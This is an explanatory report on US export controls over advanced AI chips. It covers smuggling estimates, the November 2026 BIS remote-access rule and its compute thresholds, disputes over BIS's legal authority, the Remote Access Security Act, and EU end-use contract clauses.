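The Financial Times estimated that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025. PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion* lists the newspaper's sources as dozens of sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals. The most widely available product was the B200, a Blackwell chip, sold in racks for about $489,000, roughly 50% more than similar products in the United States. Nvidia told the newspaper that there was no evidence of diversion, and the newspaper found no evidence that Nvidia was involved in it or knew about it.

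C4ADS (2026), a research organization that investigates illicit networks, counted individual shipments and found a far smaller number. The table lists these figures alongside the allegations in American prosecutions.

| Source | Value | What it covers | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times | At least $1 billion | Chips sold in China during three months of 2025 | Relies on contracts and sources that others cannot fully check |
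| C4ADS | About $13.4 million | 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China, 2023 to 2025 | Uses a six-month window of government records and counts only chips named in them |
| Department of Justice | "Billions of dollars" | Smuggling alleged against 17 defendants | Includes only cases that led to charges, which courts may not uphold |

The first two figures differ by a factor of about 75, even though the smaller one covers a longer period. Their methods explain much of the gap. C4ADS's count misses AI servers that smugglers describe as ordinary computers, while sellers' contracts in China would still show them. C4ADS considers its figure almost certainly too low.

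At $489,000 per rack, the $1 billion in the Financial Times' estimate would buy about 2,045 racks, or very roughly 16,400 chips if each rack held eight. At about $23,000 per chip, the average price in Hao Global's order, C4ADS's shipments would contain fewer than 600 chips. Multiplying the larger estimate by four would not give a reliable annual total, because the three months it covers may not have been typical.

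Megaspeed's 136,000 chips do not belong in the table because they are one company's total imports, and most of them may have stayed where they were supposed to. Adding them to an estimate of smuggling would also mix up illegal exports with renting chips in Malaysia.

None of this gives a failure rate for customer checks. To calculate one, BIS would need to know how many buyers gave false statements and how many suppliers accepted them. The known cases are only those that somebody discovered, often for reasons unrelated to the supplier's paperwork. Suppose that 1,000 customers sign end-user statements and police discover four that are false. Nobody could tell from those four cases whether four customers had lied or 100 had.

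The cases also overrepresent smugglers who are easier to catch, such as those who put their plans in text messages or have acquaintances willing to contact the police. Checks that work usually leave no public record. If a supplier asks for proof that a data center exists and the buyer stops replying, there is no shipment to trace and no one to prosecute, and the supplier may never know whether the buyer was a smuggler or a legitimate customer who had found a better price.

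## The November 2026 rule: documenting a data center's customers

Megaspeed could have told its suppliers truthfully where its servers were and who owned them without mentioning Alibaba. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have had to ask about customers like Alibaba. The remote access rule added § 744.24 to the EAR, under which a supplier may need a license because of the companies that rent computing power from a foreign data center. The law firm Wiley writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule materially narrows BIS's 2009 position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it.

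The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual description as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule. Because of an executive order, the rule uses "super intelligence" (SI) where earlier rules used "AI", but it covers the same chips.

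### When a supplier needs a license

A supplier needs a license under § 744.24 if it knows it is sending covered items to a foreign data center that gives, or will give, restricted-country companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The covered items are advanced chips (ECCN 3A090, except high-bandwidth memory), the servers that contain them (4A090), some related products, and associated software and technology. As in the older chip controls, a company's status depends on where it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 countries in Country Group D:5, but National Law Review gives the number as 22, so a supplier should check the regulation itself.

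The license requirement can apply whatever country the data center is in. A supplier that could ship to Germany without a license in October may now need one because of who rents the chips there. License exceptions are unavailable unless BIS provides otherwise. BIS can also notify a company that a particular shipment needs a license, even if the company had no reason to suspect a problem.

**Direct and indirect access.** Computing power counts toward the threshold whether a restricted-country company rents it from the data center or through a reseller. In the rule's preamble, where BIS explains the regulation, a passage quoted by Holland & Knight also covers customers from other countries that train models for a restricted-country company, participate in that training, or provide models to such a company.

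Suppose a French company rents 800 H100s to train a speech model for a Chinese carmaker. The French company is the data center's customer, but the computing is "for" the carmaker. The case is harder if the French company trains the model for its own products and sells the carmaker a copy a year later. The preamble seems to cover this too, but it is unclear whether all 800 chips would count, or for how long.

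**Linked data centers.** The threshold applies to one data center or to several linked ones. Sites are linked if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole", and a digital connection is enough. Two buildings would be linked if their software moves jobs to whichever has free chips, but probably not if they merely have the same owner and billing system. Without this provision, an operator could stay under the limit by splitting a large cluster between two addresses.

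BIS will review applications case by case, but it generally presumes denial of licenses for direct sales to restricted-country companies. A Chinese company may therefore have a better chance of renting Blackwell chips in Osaka than of buying them. This fits Heim and Egan's argument that access is easier to control than exported chips. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS has not explained which factors it will consider.

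### The threshold in chips and racks

BIS did not say how much hardware it takes to reach 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, so National Law Review made its own estimates. The table gives the smallest number of each product that exceeds the threshold.

| Hardware | Approximate TPP of each | Number needed | Their aggregate TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 | 12,000,656 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 | 12,007,506 |
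| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 | 12,024,000 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 | 12,042,000 |
| GB200 NVL72 rack, with 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 | 12,960,000 |
| GB300 NVL72 rack, with 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 | 15,552,000 |

An operator would need 95 eight-chip H100 servers to exceed the threshold, but only four GB300 racks. Three GB300 racks come to 11,664,000, so renting out a fourth can take a data center from just under the threshold to well over it.

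A B300 already has 3.4 times the TPP of an H100, so this threshold will probably age as the supercomputer limits did.

### What the supplier has to collect

Under Note 3 to § 744.24(a)(1), a supplier that wants to show it lacked knowledge of a restricted use must obtain information about the data center's own customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. This applies even if the supplier sees no red flags. Under BIS's older know-your-customer guidance, a supplier that saw none could rely on what the buyer told it.

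The data center must check whether anyone in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls each customer. BIS said it wanted to stop companies from avoiding the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". For example, a Chinese company might move its AI business into a new company in Singapore and keep control through a chain of shareholders.

The checks in Note 3 seem to cover more companies than the license requirement does. For example, a person living in Shanghai might be the majority owner of a Singaporean software company. The main text appears to leave the company out because it has its headquarters in Singapore and no parent company, but the data center must still identify the owner. Holland & Knight think the note may extend "ultimate parent" to cover control as well as ownership. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote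 Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the license requirement itself as covering companies that people in restricted countries own or control.

A cautious supplier would count that company's computing toward the threshold. A small Chinese shareholding in a large public company is less worrying, but the data center may still have to record it. None of the law firms describes a minimum percentage in Note 3, whereas Commerce's 2024 proposal for cloud providers set a 25% threshold for identifying owners who lacked substantial control.

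If the data center declines or is unable to provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use. Even if the data center has a good reason, such as a confidentiality agreement with its customers, the supplier must resolve the red flag before shipping. In May 2025, BIS had only suggested that an operator's inability to identify its users was a warning sign.

The supplier could sometimes resolve the problem by establishing the data center's size. If the data center will have only 700 H100s after the delivery and no links to other sites, its total capacity will be 11,082,400 TPP, so it cannot exceed the threshold whoever its customers are. For a larger data center, a useful file would give each customer's ultimate parent and controlling owners, how much computing the customer can use, and whether the customer works for someone else. BIS has not defined "sufficient"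 information, so suppliers will probably ask for different things at first.

Megaspeed had already signed up Apex when its recorded imports began, so under the new rule a truthful answer about future customers would have led the supplier to Alibaba's headquarters in China. If Megaspeed had refused to answer, that would have created a presumption of knowledge. But if it had supplied a false customer list, a supplier without other evidence might well have accepted it.

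The duties also apply to companies that put the chips into their own products. The EAR's *de minimis* provisions often exclude foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of controlled American parts. A foreign server maker that knows of a restricted use anywhere in the supply chain cannot rely on those provisions for the covered American chips in its servers.

Finally, a supplier that ships chips without a license must notify the recipient that a later change to a restricted use requires a license. Katten reads this as requiring written notice. According to Jones Day, the notice must also explain that whoever uses or transfers the chips for that purpose must obtain the license. National Law Review adds that the supplier must tell the recipient to follow BIS's know-your-customer guidance.

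### Changes of use and the 90-day deadline

BIS covers customers who arrive after delivery by treating a change from a permitted use to a restricted one as an in-country transfer, even if the chips stay in the same rack. Whoever makes the change needs a license. Morrison Foerster points out that this includes a party that wasn't involved in the original sale, such as a company that buys the data center later.

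An American operator abroad has the same duty. WilmerHale finds no exception for data centers that US-headquartered companies run in other countries.

Operators that were already renting a significant amount of computing power to restricted-country companies before the rule have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a license. If the Chinese customer in the earlier example uses a hundred eight-chip H100 servers, the Malaysian operator is over the threshold and has to meet this deadline.

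The legal basis for the deadline is unclear. Continuing an old rental is not obviously a change of use, so it may not be a transfer. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition the license would lift or define "significant", though BIS appears to mean the 12,000,000 threshold.

An operator that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to a company that plans to buy more chips, but less so to one that already has enough servers for several years. An operator also has to *obtain* the license by the deadline, which depends partly on how fast BIS works. Legal 500 lists, as one of the rule's unanswered questions, what happens to applicants that still have no license after 90 days.

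### Two customers and 800 chips

Suppose a Japanese operator has 5,000 H100s at two linked sites in Osaka and Tokyo. It rents 500 in Osaka to the Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese games company. It has no other restricted-country customers, and with so many chips it is nowhere near having a Chinese company as its main user, which could raise a separate problem under an older control. The games company's access comes to:

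500 × 15,832 = 7,916,000 TPP

The operator needs no license for this rental under § 744.24. In January 2027, the Japanese subsidiary of a different Chinese company asks for 300 H100s in Tokyo. The second customer's access would be:

300 × 15,832 = 4,749,600 TPP

Together they would have 12,665,600. Whether the operator needs a license depends on whether BIS adds the two customers together. WilmerHale says the threshold counts the access that companies covered by the rule receive at linked data centers, which suggests a combined total. Katten describes the threshold as more than 12,000,000 provided to "a" restricted-country company and recommends tracking computing power for each customer group. If BIS counts each customer separately, as Katten's wording suggests, neither is close to the limit.

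The preamble does not settle whether to count customers' chips separately or together, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refers to access for "an entity" in one passage and for "companies" in others. Counting them separately would better fit the concern about training large models, since two unrelated companies with a few hundred chips each cannot do what one company could do with all of them. Counting them together would make it harder for a Chinese buyer to spread an order among apparently unrelated companies. Until BIS clarifies this, counting them together is safer.

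If the operator does so, its next step depends on where the 300 chips come from:

- If they are already in Tokyo and a Japanese bank was using them, giving them to the Chinese customer would be an in-country transfer, so the operator needs a license before it gives the customer access.
- If it has to buy them, the supplier will ask about its customers. A full answer gives the supplier knowledge that the data center will exceed the threshold, and a refusal creates a presumption of it. The supplier needs a license in the first case and, unless it resolves the red flag, in the second.
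- If it offers the new customer only 257 chips, the total is 757 H100s, or 11,984,824 TPP, and no license is necessary.

The operator could also put the new customer in a building that is not linked to Osaka. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating restricted-country customers from the rest. Another reason to do this is that the license requirement applies to items going to a data center that exceeds the threshold, and does not seem to depend on which customer will use them. If the operator gave the two Chinese customers all 800 chips, a supplier might then need a license to send the data center a server for a Japanese hospital.

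### The exemption for recommender systems

BIS exempted computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", such as software that suggests products in an online shop or videos on a social media site. It reasoned that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security as other AI. Without the exemption, a Chinese retailer that runs its international website from Singapore might have needed a licensed data center to recommend products to its customers.

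The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" commercial products, services or content, based on information such as users' behavior and past purchases. Software that generates text, images, video or other new content does not qualify. If the retailer's customers can also ask a chatbot about the shoes, the chips that run the chatbot are outside the exemption. Chips that rank products during the day and train a language model at night are also outside it.

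The supplier must file a report with BIS online. According to Katten, the report must identify the customer, state the aggregate TPP and describe the checks the supplier carried out. The checks matter because the hardware provides little evidence of what the customer is doing. A data center operator can see that 1,000 chips are busy, but may have to take the retailer's word that they are generating product recommendations.

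It is also unclear whether the exemption covers existing arrangements for more than 90 days. In the preamble's summary, BIS says the license requirement "will not apply" to commercial recommender systems. But Katten found another passage that allows operators serving these systems to continue for 90 days and then requires them to get a license. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it.

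The two statements might be compatible if the exemption covers only new shipments, for which there is a supplier to file the report. An operator with chips already installed would then need a license. That would be strange, though, because the same recommender system would need a license on old servers but not on new ones. American courts generally give a regulation's text more weight than its preamble, so the exemption probably covers installed chips as well as new shipments. An operator that needs certainty should ask BIS well before 17 February.

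### Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil

The same rule created a simpler requirement for five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Since 19 November, a supplier has generally needed a license to send advanced chips or servers to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, in any quantity and for any use. A supplier needs a license to send a single H100 server to a Brazilian university, and so does someone in Malaysia who sells a used one to a neighboring company.

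Legal 500 estimates that this brings the number of countries with such a requirement to about 45. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also warned that governments tolerating evasion of the rule could face import restrictions or a less favorable place in the US export-control system.

BIS reviews applications case by case. Most license exceptions are unavailable, although one for manufacturing advanced computing products remains. Suppliers have 30 days to complete deliveries that were on their way when the rule took effect.

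The requirement does not apply if the final recipient or end user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. The supplier must instead report each month's transactions to BIS under § 743.10. The report identifies:

- the parties and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the product's name, stock number, detailed export classification and TPP
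- the quantity and the date of the transaction

Suppliers have very little time to prepare the report, which is due on the first business day of the following month. A supplier that ships servers to an American cloud company in Malaysia on Friday, 29 January 2027 must report them by Monday, 1 February, so it will need to collect the information before shipping.

This exclusion gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, which have to wait for a license. BIS presumably expects American companies to be less likely to divert chips and easier to punish if they do. But the exclusion removes only the country requirement. § 744.24 still applies if an American company's data center in Malaysia gives Chinese customers more than 12,000,000 TPP.

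### The United Arab Emirates

Law firms disagree about whether the rule changed anything for the UAE. Holland & Knight describes a "new license requirement" for chips going there, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved companies. Legal 500 reports that the rule preserves the favorable treatment BIS introduced in July 2026, under which approved companies remain exempt and BIS presumes that it will approve license applications for other transfers.

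Legal 500's description is probably closer to the practical effect. BIS names only five countries when it introduces the additional requirement in its summary, and suppliers already needed licenses for most Emirati buyers after July. The requirement may be new mainly in its wording. BIS had moved the UAE out of the country groups to which the older chip controls apply, and the November rule ended the remaining worldwide license requirement. BIS would have had to state a requirement for the UAE separately to keep one.

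Approved Emirati companies must still comply with § 744.24, so G42's approval does not by itself allow it to rent more than the threshold amount to Chinese companies.

### Is the threshold too low?

WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" and expects it to affect more companies than the Diffusion Rule's limit for small orders. That limit, however, applied to all the chips a company bought in a year. The new threshold covers only the computing power that restricted-country companies can use, so a data center with 100,000 H100s and no such customers is below it.

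The threshold is low if the aim is to stop Chinese companies from training the most advanced models, since 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. But BIS also wants to restrict the *running* of advanced models, including for cyber-espionage and weapons development. A low threshold is easier to defend for that purpose, because a few hundred chips can run a capable model that someone else trained.

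The lack of a minimum rental period is harder to justify. None of the law firms describes one. At Heim and Egan's assumed price of $5 per chip-hour, renting 758 H100s costs about $33 million for a year but only about $640,000 for a week. A Chinese animation company that rented them for one week to finish a film would apparently need the same authorization as a company building a permanent AI service.

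Cloud companies also have to decide what "access" means when customers share chips. Suppose ten Chinese customers can each use up to 100 H100s on demand, but they rarely use more than 200 between them. The 1,000 chips they are entitled to use total 15,832,000 TPP, which is over the threshold, while the 200 they normally use total only 3,166,400. An operator could avoid the uncertainty by capping their combined use at 757 chips, but some customers would then be unable to use capacity they had paid for when they needed it.

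### Checking the customers' customers

Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026), by Torres Trade Law, points out that workloads may move between connected sites and that intermediaries may hide who ultimately receives the computing power. A reseller might rent 1,000 chips and divide them among 50 customers, some of whom are building models for their own clients. The data center would have a contract only with the reseller, and the chip supplier would be one step further removed from the customers.

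Egan and Heim had argued that identity checks would be cheap because they would affect only a few enormous customers. That argument is weaker for § 744.24. If BIS adds together the capacity of all restricted-country customers, 95 companies with one H100 server each can exceed the threshold, so a large data center would have to check the ownership of its small customers too, including those it serves through resellers. It could reduce the work by setting a firm limit on the total capacity available to customers it has not checked.

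Operators may also be reluctant to give suppliers their customer lists, because a server maker could use a list to sell to those customers directly. An independent auditor could reduce this risk by examining the list and certifying how much computing power restricted-country companies can use, without naming the other customers. The certificate would give the supplier better evidence than the operator's own statement, but BIS would need to confirm that it is sufficient.

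Even good checks at every data center would miss some large customers. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of three unrelated operators, for a total of 33,247,200 TPP. That is nearly three times the threshold, but each operator would stay below it. The chips would be poorly suited to training one large model because the three sites could not exchange data quickly enough. They could run a finished model fairly easily, since each site can answer different users' questions. If the customer connected the sites with its own software, they might count as linked, but the operators would have no obvious way to find out.

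## The dispute over whether renting out computing is an export

Some lawyers doubt that BIS can regulate who uses chips that left the United States years ago. BIS gets its power from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and WilmerHale writes that the November 2026 rule appears to expand that power by regulating a service that foreign companies provide. An operator that applies for a license by 17 February accepts that BIS can regulate who uses these chips.

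The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presents the rule as a smaller change, "further aligning" the treatment of remote access with existing controls on physical shipments. If BIS can ask where chips are going and for whom, it can presumably also ask who will use them over the internet. Critics say that renting out computing moves nothing across a border and that BIS took the same view in its 2009 opinion. They add that BIS supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests it thought it lacked that power.

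### What the 2018 Act lets BIS control

The Act covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers of "items". The U.S. Code (2020) defines an item as "a commodity, software, or technology", and an export includes "the shipment or transmission of the item out of the United States". An H100 chip is a commodity, but an hour of its computing time is not obviously any of the three.

The dispute matters less for suppliers than it might seem, because an American company that ships servers to Osaka is exporting them whether or not renting out their computing power is also an export. The U.S. Code lets the Commerce Department require licenses for controlled items and restrict exports for end uses that it considers a threat. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) only has to treat the rental as an end use of the exported chips. The statute ties threatening end uses to weapons, terrorism,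 foreign military programs and attacks on infrastructure, so a supplier could argue that a Chinese film studio's rental has nothing to do with them. But BIS's general power to license controlled items doesn't depend on that list, so the supplier's duty is probably the hardest part of the rule to challenge.

BIS has more trouble justifying the operator's duty. When an operator rents installed chips to a new customer, BIS relies on the definition of an in-country transfer, which is "a change in the end-use or end user" of an item within the same foreign country. Suppose the Malaysian operator takes 800 H100s back from a local bank and rents them to a Chinese carmaker. In everyday language, the chips have a new user. The operator could answer that it has been the user all along and still uses the chips to provide cloud services. Its supplier may well have accepted an end-user statement saying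 so.

The better answer may depend on the service. A carmaker that rents whole servers and installs its own software controls what they do, so it is natural to call the carmaker the user. That is less natural when the carmaker only sends questions to a chatbot on the operator's servers. BIS's argument is therefore more convincing for the rented servers.

The words "within the same foreign country" are also hard to apply, because the chips are in Malaysia and the carmaker's engineers are in China. The operator might argue that the change involves two countries, so the phrase doesn't cover it, and that it hasn't reexported anything either. BIS can reply that the phrase refers to where the chips are. That seems the better reading, because otherwise the operator would need a license if the engineers moved to Kuala Lumpur but not if they stayed in Shenzhen.

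BIS could look for support in another part of the Act, the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President* section. That section applies controls whatever the nature of the underlying transaction, so calling a deal a service contract does not exempt an export or transfer, but there must still be an export or transfer. The section also lets the government regulate some activities in which no item moves, but only by Americans and only for a short list of subjects such as missiles, chemical weapons and foreign military, security or intelligence services. This power does not cover the Malaysian operator, which is not American, and an online retailer is not among the listed subjects.

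The Act also allows "any other action as is necessary" to carry it out. If that phrase covered all rented computing, BIS could regulate almost any service that used a controlled item, and the short list would serve little purpose.

An operator that won this argument might not gain much. BIS could still refuse licenses for the operator's future servers, and the Act lets BIS impose license conditions on foreign companies. Chips for Malaysia now generally need a license, so the argument matters most for servers that were already there in November 2026.

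Bringing a case would also be difficult. The U.S. Code exempts most of BIS's work under the Act from the usual federal rulemaking requirements and from the usual route for suing an agency. A company would need a more basic argument, such as that BIS had exceeded its powers, and its best chance to make that argument might be in defending itself against a penalty. By early December 2026, no lawsuit against the rule had attracted much attention. BIS could still revise the rule in response to public comments.

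### The 50% reading of the 2023 rule

BIS also maintains that § 744.23, the 2023 control on chips "for an entity" from a restricted country, already covered some of these arrangements. According to WilmerHale, BIS now says this includes chips for a data center when a company from such a country is the purchaser or the "exclusive or primary (greater than 50 percent of total compute) remote end user".

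The claim about purchasers is easy to accept. If a Chinese company buys servers and keeps them in someone else's building in Malaysia, the servers are plainly for that company. The claim about main users is also somewhat persuasive. If a Chinese company pays in advance for a new data center and uses every chip in it, most people would say the operator bought the chips for that company.

But the words "for an entity" don't suggest a 50% threshold. National Law Review (2026) points out that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention computing delivered as a service, and describes BIS's position as retroactive.

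The 50% line also produces odd results. The table assumes that a supplier is sending H100s to a foreign data center and knows that one Chinese company will rent the number shown.

| Chips in the data center | Rented to the Chinese company | License under § 744.23, as BIS reads it | License under § 744.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51 (51%) | Yes | No |
| 700 | 400 (57%) | Yes | No |
| 2,000 | 1,200 (60%) | Yes | Yes |
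| 100,000 | 40,000 (40%) | No | Yes |

Before November 2026, the supplier would have needed a license because of a customer with 51 chips but not because of one with 40,000. The new threshold fixes this problem for large data centers and keeps the older control for small ones. A supplier to a 700-chip data center should still ask whether one Chinese company will use more than half of it. It is unclear whether BIS would combine the shares of two unrelated Chinese companies with 30% each, since the quoted wording refers to a single user.

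Few lawyers seem to have read the 2023 rule this way. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explained the restriction on chips "to or for" these companies as a way to stop them from buying through foreign subsidiaries and branches. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* says that export controls did not bar data centers from providing remote access before November 2026. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says only that the earlier rules "arguably" did not prevent it. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past data center projects "significant but contestable".

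BIS had encouraged the narrower reading. If it believed that every data center whose main user was Chinese already needed licensed chips, it could have said so in its 2023 request for comments on cloud access or its May 2025 policy statement.

### Past sales and fair notice

BIS says that companies that violate § 744.23 "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure", which is a company's report to BIS of its own violation. BIS usually treats such a report as a reason to lower the penalty.

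Suppose an American supplier sold $30 million of servers to the Malaysian operator in 2024, knowing that one Chinese customer would use all of them. On BIS's reading, the supplier needed a license and could face a penalty of up to $60 million. If it had known only that the operator ran a cloud business, it would be in a much better position, because § 744.23 depends on what the exporter knew.

Disclosure could draw attention to a sale that BIS might never have questioned. It could also harm the operator, because General Prohibition 10 might leave it with servers that no informed repair company would service. Keeping quiet is also risky, because the supplier must keep its records and a former employee may go to BIS first.

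The supplier's main defense would be fair notice. American courts generally do not let an agency punish a company for breaking a rule whose meaning the company could not reasonably have known. The supplier could cite the 2009 opinion and the 2023 request for comments. BIS could answer that the words "for an entity" were public, and that its advisory opinions addressed particular facts. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) also says that BIS never intended those opinions as comprehensive rules for cloud computing.

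This defense looks strong for an ordinary cloud company whose Chinese customer slowly grew to 55% of its business. It is weaker for a supplier that knew a Chinese company was paying for the whole data center. It offers no protection for sales made since BIS published its view.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The bill that BIS supported would settle much of the argument about the agency's authority. The *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), as printed in the Congressional Record, would add remote access to the activities that the 2018 Act covers. It defines remote access as a foreign person's access to a controlled item over a network from a different location. The Commerce Secretary would first have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The definition covers both negligent and deliberate access, but the bill would not lower the standard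 for criminal liability.

The bill would not itself prohibit any rental. BIS would still have to decide which items, users and uses needed a license, and keep two congressional committees informed as it wrote the regulations.

The House passed an earlier version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced it in April 2025. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0, and the House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a Senate version in December 2025, which went to the Banking Committee.

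The two versions differ considerably, as a comparison by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy shows in IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*.

| | House version | Senate version |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything subject to US export jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List |
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, organizations and people of China, Hong Kong, Macau, Iran, North Korea and Russia |
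| Services | Any access over a network | Infrastructure as a service only |

IAPS considers the Senate's list of services too narrow. The bill would not cover a Chinese company that trained a model on a "platform" service, in which the cloud provider manages the servers and much of the software. The House version is too broad, since it could let the government restrict a great deal of ordinary online software, as well as access to American AI models.

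The question of what counts as an export has already come up with AI models. IAPS describes a letter in which the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that it needed a license to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals. The letter referred to sending a model out of the United States, and it was unclear whether that included letting foreigners use the model online while its weights stayed in place. Anthropic shut off access, apparently assuming that it did.

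In the House debate, Lawler said that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items". FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, wrote in June that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when someone trains a model remotely. Critics of the November rule can quote both statements, but they are fairly weak evidence, because supporters of a bill have reason to emphasize the gap it would fill, and what members of Congress say in 2026 reveals little about what Congress meant in 2018. Representative Amo, a Democrat who also spoke for the bill, said only that current law did not "explicitly" cover remote access.

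BIS's support for the bill makes it harder for the agency to argue that a supplier should have understood in 2023 that the law already covered rentals. That support does not prove that BIS thought it had no authority over them, since an agency may ask for clearer authority just to avoid lawsuits.

Lawler's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed attaching the text to another bill, but the Senate had not passed the measure by mid-November 2026. Like the Chip Security Act, it will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends.

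### Data centers inside the United States

The November rule does not cover chips that stay in Virginia because, as National Law Review explains, § 744.24 restricts only exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries. Renting out a server is normally not a deemed export either, because a customer that only runs its own program on the server receives no controlled technology or source code.

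A Chinese company that wants to rent 1,000 H100s may therefore need its provider to get a license if the chips are in Osaka, but this rule doesn't require one if they are in Virginia. There is a reasonable case for treating the two differently, because American officials can get a court order for records in Virginia much more easily than in Malaysia, and an American provider that breaks the law has more to lose. But officials can only get records that the provider has kept, and no rule requires the Virginia provider to find out who owns its foreign customers, since Commerce never finalized its 2024 proposal on customer identification.

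BIS probably can't close this gap by reinterpreting the law again, because there is no export to attach a condition to. The Remote Access Security Act could close it, because the House definition depends on the user being in a different place from the chips, whichever country the chips are in. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes the bill as an attempt to bring some foreign use of computing hosted in the United States under export controls.

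Representatives John Moolenaar, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, proposed a narrower bill in June 2026. It was untitled at first but appears to be the bill now called the Cloud Security Act. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) reports that American cloud companies would have to check whether certain foreign customers were using US data centers to train AI models. The bill would also help providers report suspected misuse to the government. Gottheimer said it would give them the "legal clarity" to do so, which suggests that reporting would be voluntary.

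Legal protection for reporting could be useful, because a provider may worry that disclosing a customer's activity would break a confidentiality agreement or privacy law. But a provider that reports a large customer may lose that customer's business, so voluntary reports will probably come mostly from companies that were already cautious. Commerce's 2024 proposal would have required reports of certain training runs.

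### Objections to the rule's reach and its gaps

Nvidia had warned customers that the Remote Access Security Act could expose both them and Nvidia to legal action, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*, which relays a CNBC report of 17 November 2026. Nvidia also indicated that it would not sell to customers that rent more than 50% of their chips to Chinese companies. BIS's reading of § 744.23 uses the same figure, though it isn't clear which came first. A customer with 100,000 chips could satisfy Nvidia's limit and still be far over the new threshold.

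Governments such as Malaysia's could object that an American agency is now deciding whom a local company may serve from a local building. The objection may matter in diplomacy, but it is weak under American law because the 2018 Act expressly covers in-country transfers by foreigners.

The Act's policy section is more helpful to them. According to that section, controls work best when several countries adopt them, and less well when one country restricts goods that are widely available elsewhere. BIS can fairly reply that few companies outside the United States sell anything comparable to Nvidia's newest chips, though that reply will weaken if Chinese manufacturers begin to export competitive chips in large numbers. BIS's threat to penalize countries that tolerate evasion also fits poorly with the cooperation that the Act recommends.

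The opposite complaint is that China can still get too much computing power. Writing before the rule, IAPS cited reports that Chinese companies could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would increase China's advanced AI computing by about 60%. These figures imply that China has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents from other sources.

Small rentals could not easily replace so much capacity. If customers from restricted countries used no more than 757 H100s at each unlinked data center, they would need about 885 data centers to reach 670,000. The larger gaps in the restrictions are the licenses BIS may grant and the data centers inside the United States. The exemption for recommender systems could also be large, because shopping and video companies use a lot of computing power. The United States has also licensed sales of H200s directly to China. The Institute for Security and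 Technology says these sales give China high-end chips it would not otherwise have.

The reported total does not measure how much computing the rule will take away, because some of the rented chips may already be in the United States. If Chinese companies moved a tenth of the total, or 67,000 chips, from Malaysia to Virginia, they would be using about 88 times the threshold amount, and the rule would not require a license for any of it.

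## End-use terms in chip, cloud and loan contracts

A contract can restrict the use of rented computing power even if a court decides that renting it out is not an export, because the parties only have to agree to the restriction. Suppliers, data centers and banks have begun to use such terms, though they rarely publish their contracts. The European Union requires exporters of certain goods to include an end-use clause in their contracts and has published a model clause.

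### The EU's "no re-export to Russia" clause

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU banned many exports to Russia, but traders could still buy the goods through other countries. EU sanctions generally bind only people and companies that are from the EU or do business there, so a distributor in Kazakhstan may break no EU law by reselling a European component to a Russian factory. The EAR bind whoever holds a controlled chip, even abroad. In the EU, Article 12g of Regulation 833/2014 instead requires the European exporter to get the buyer's promise not to re-export the goods to Russia.

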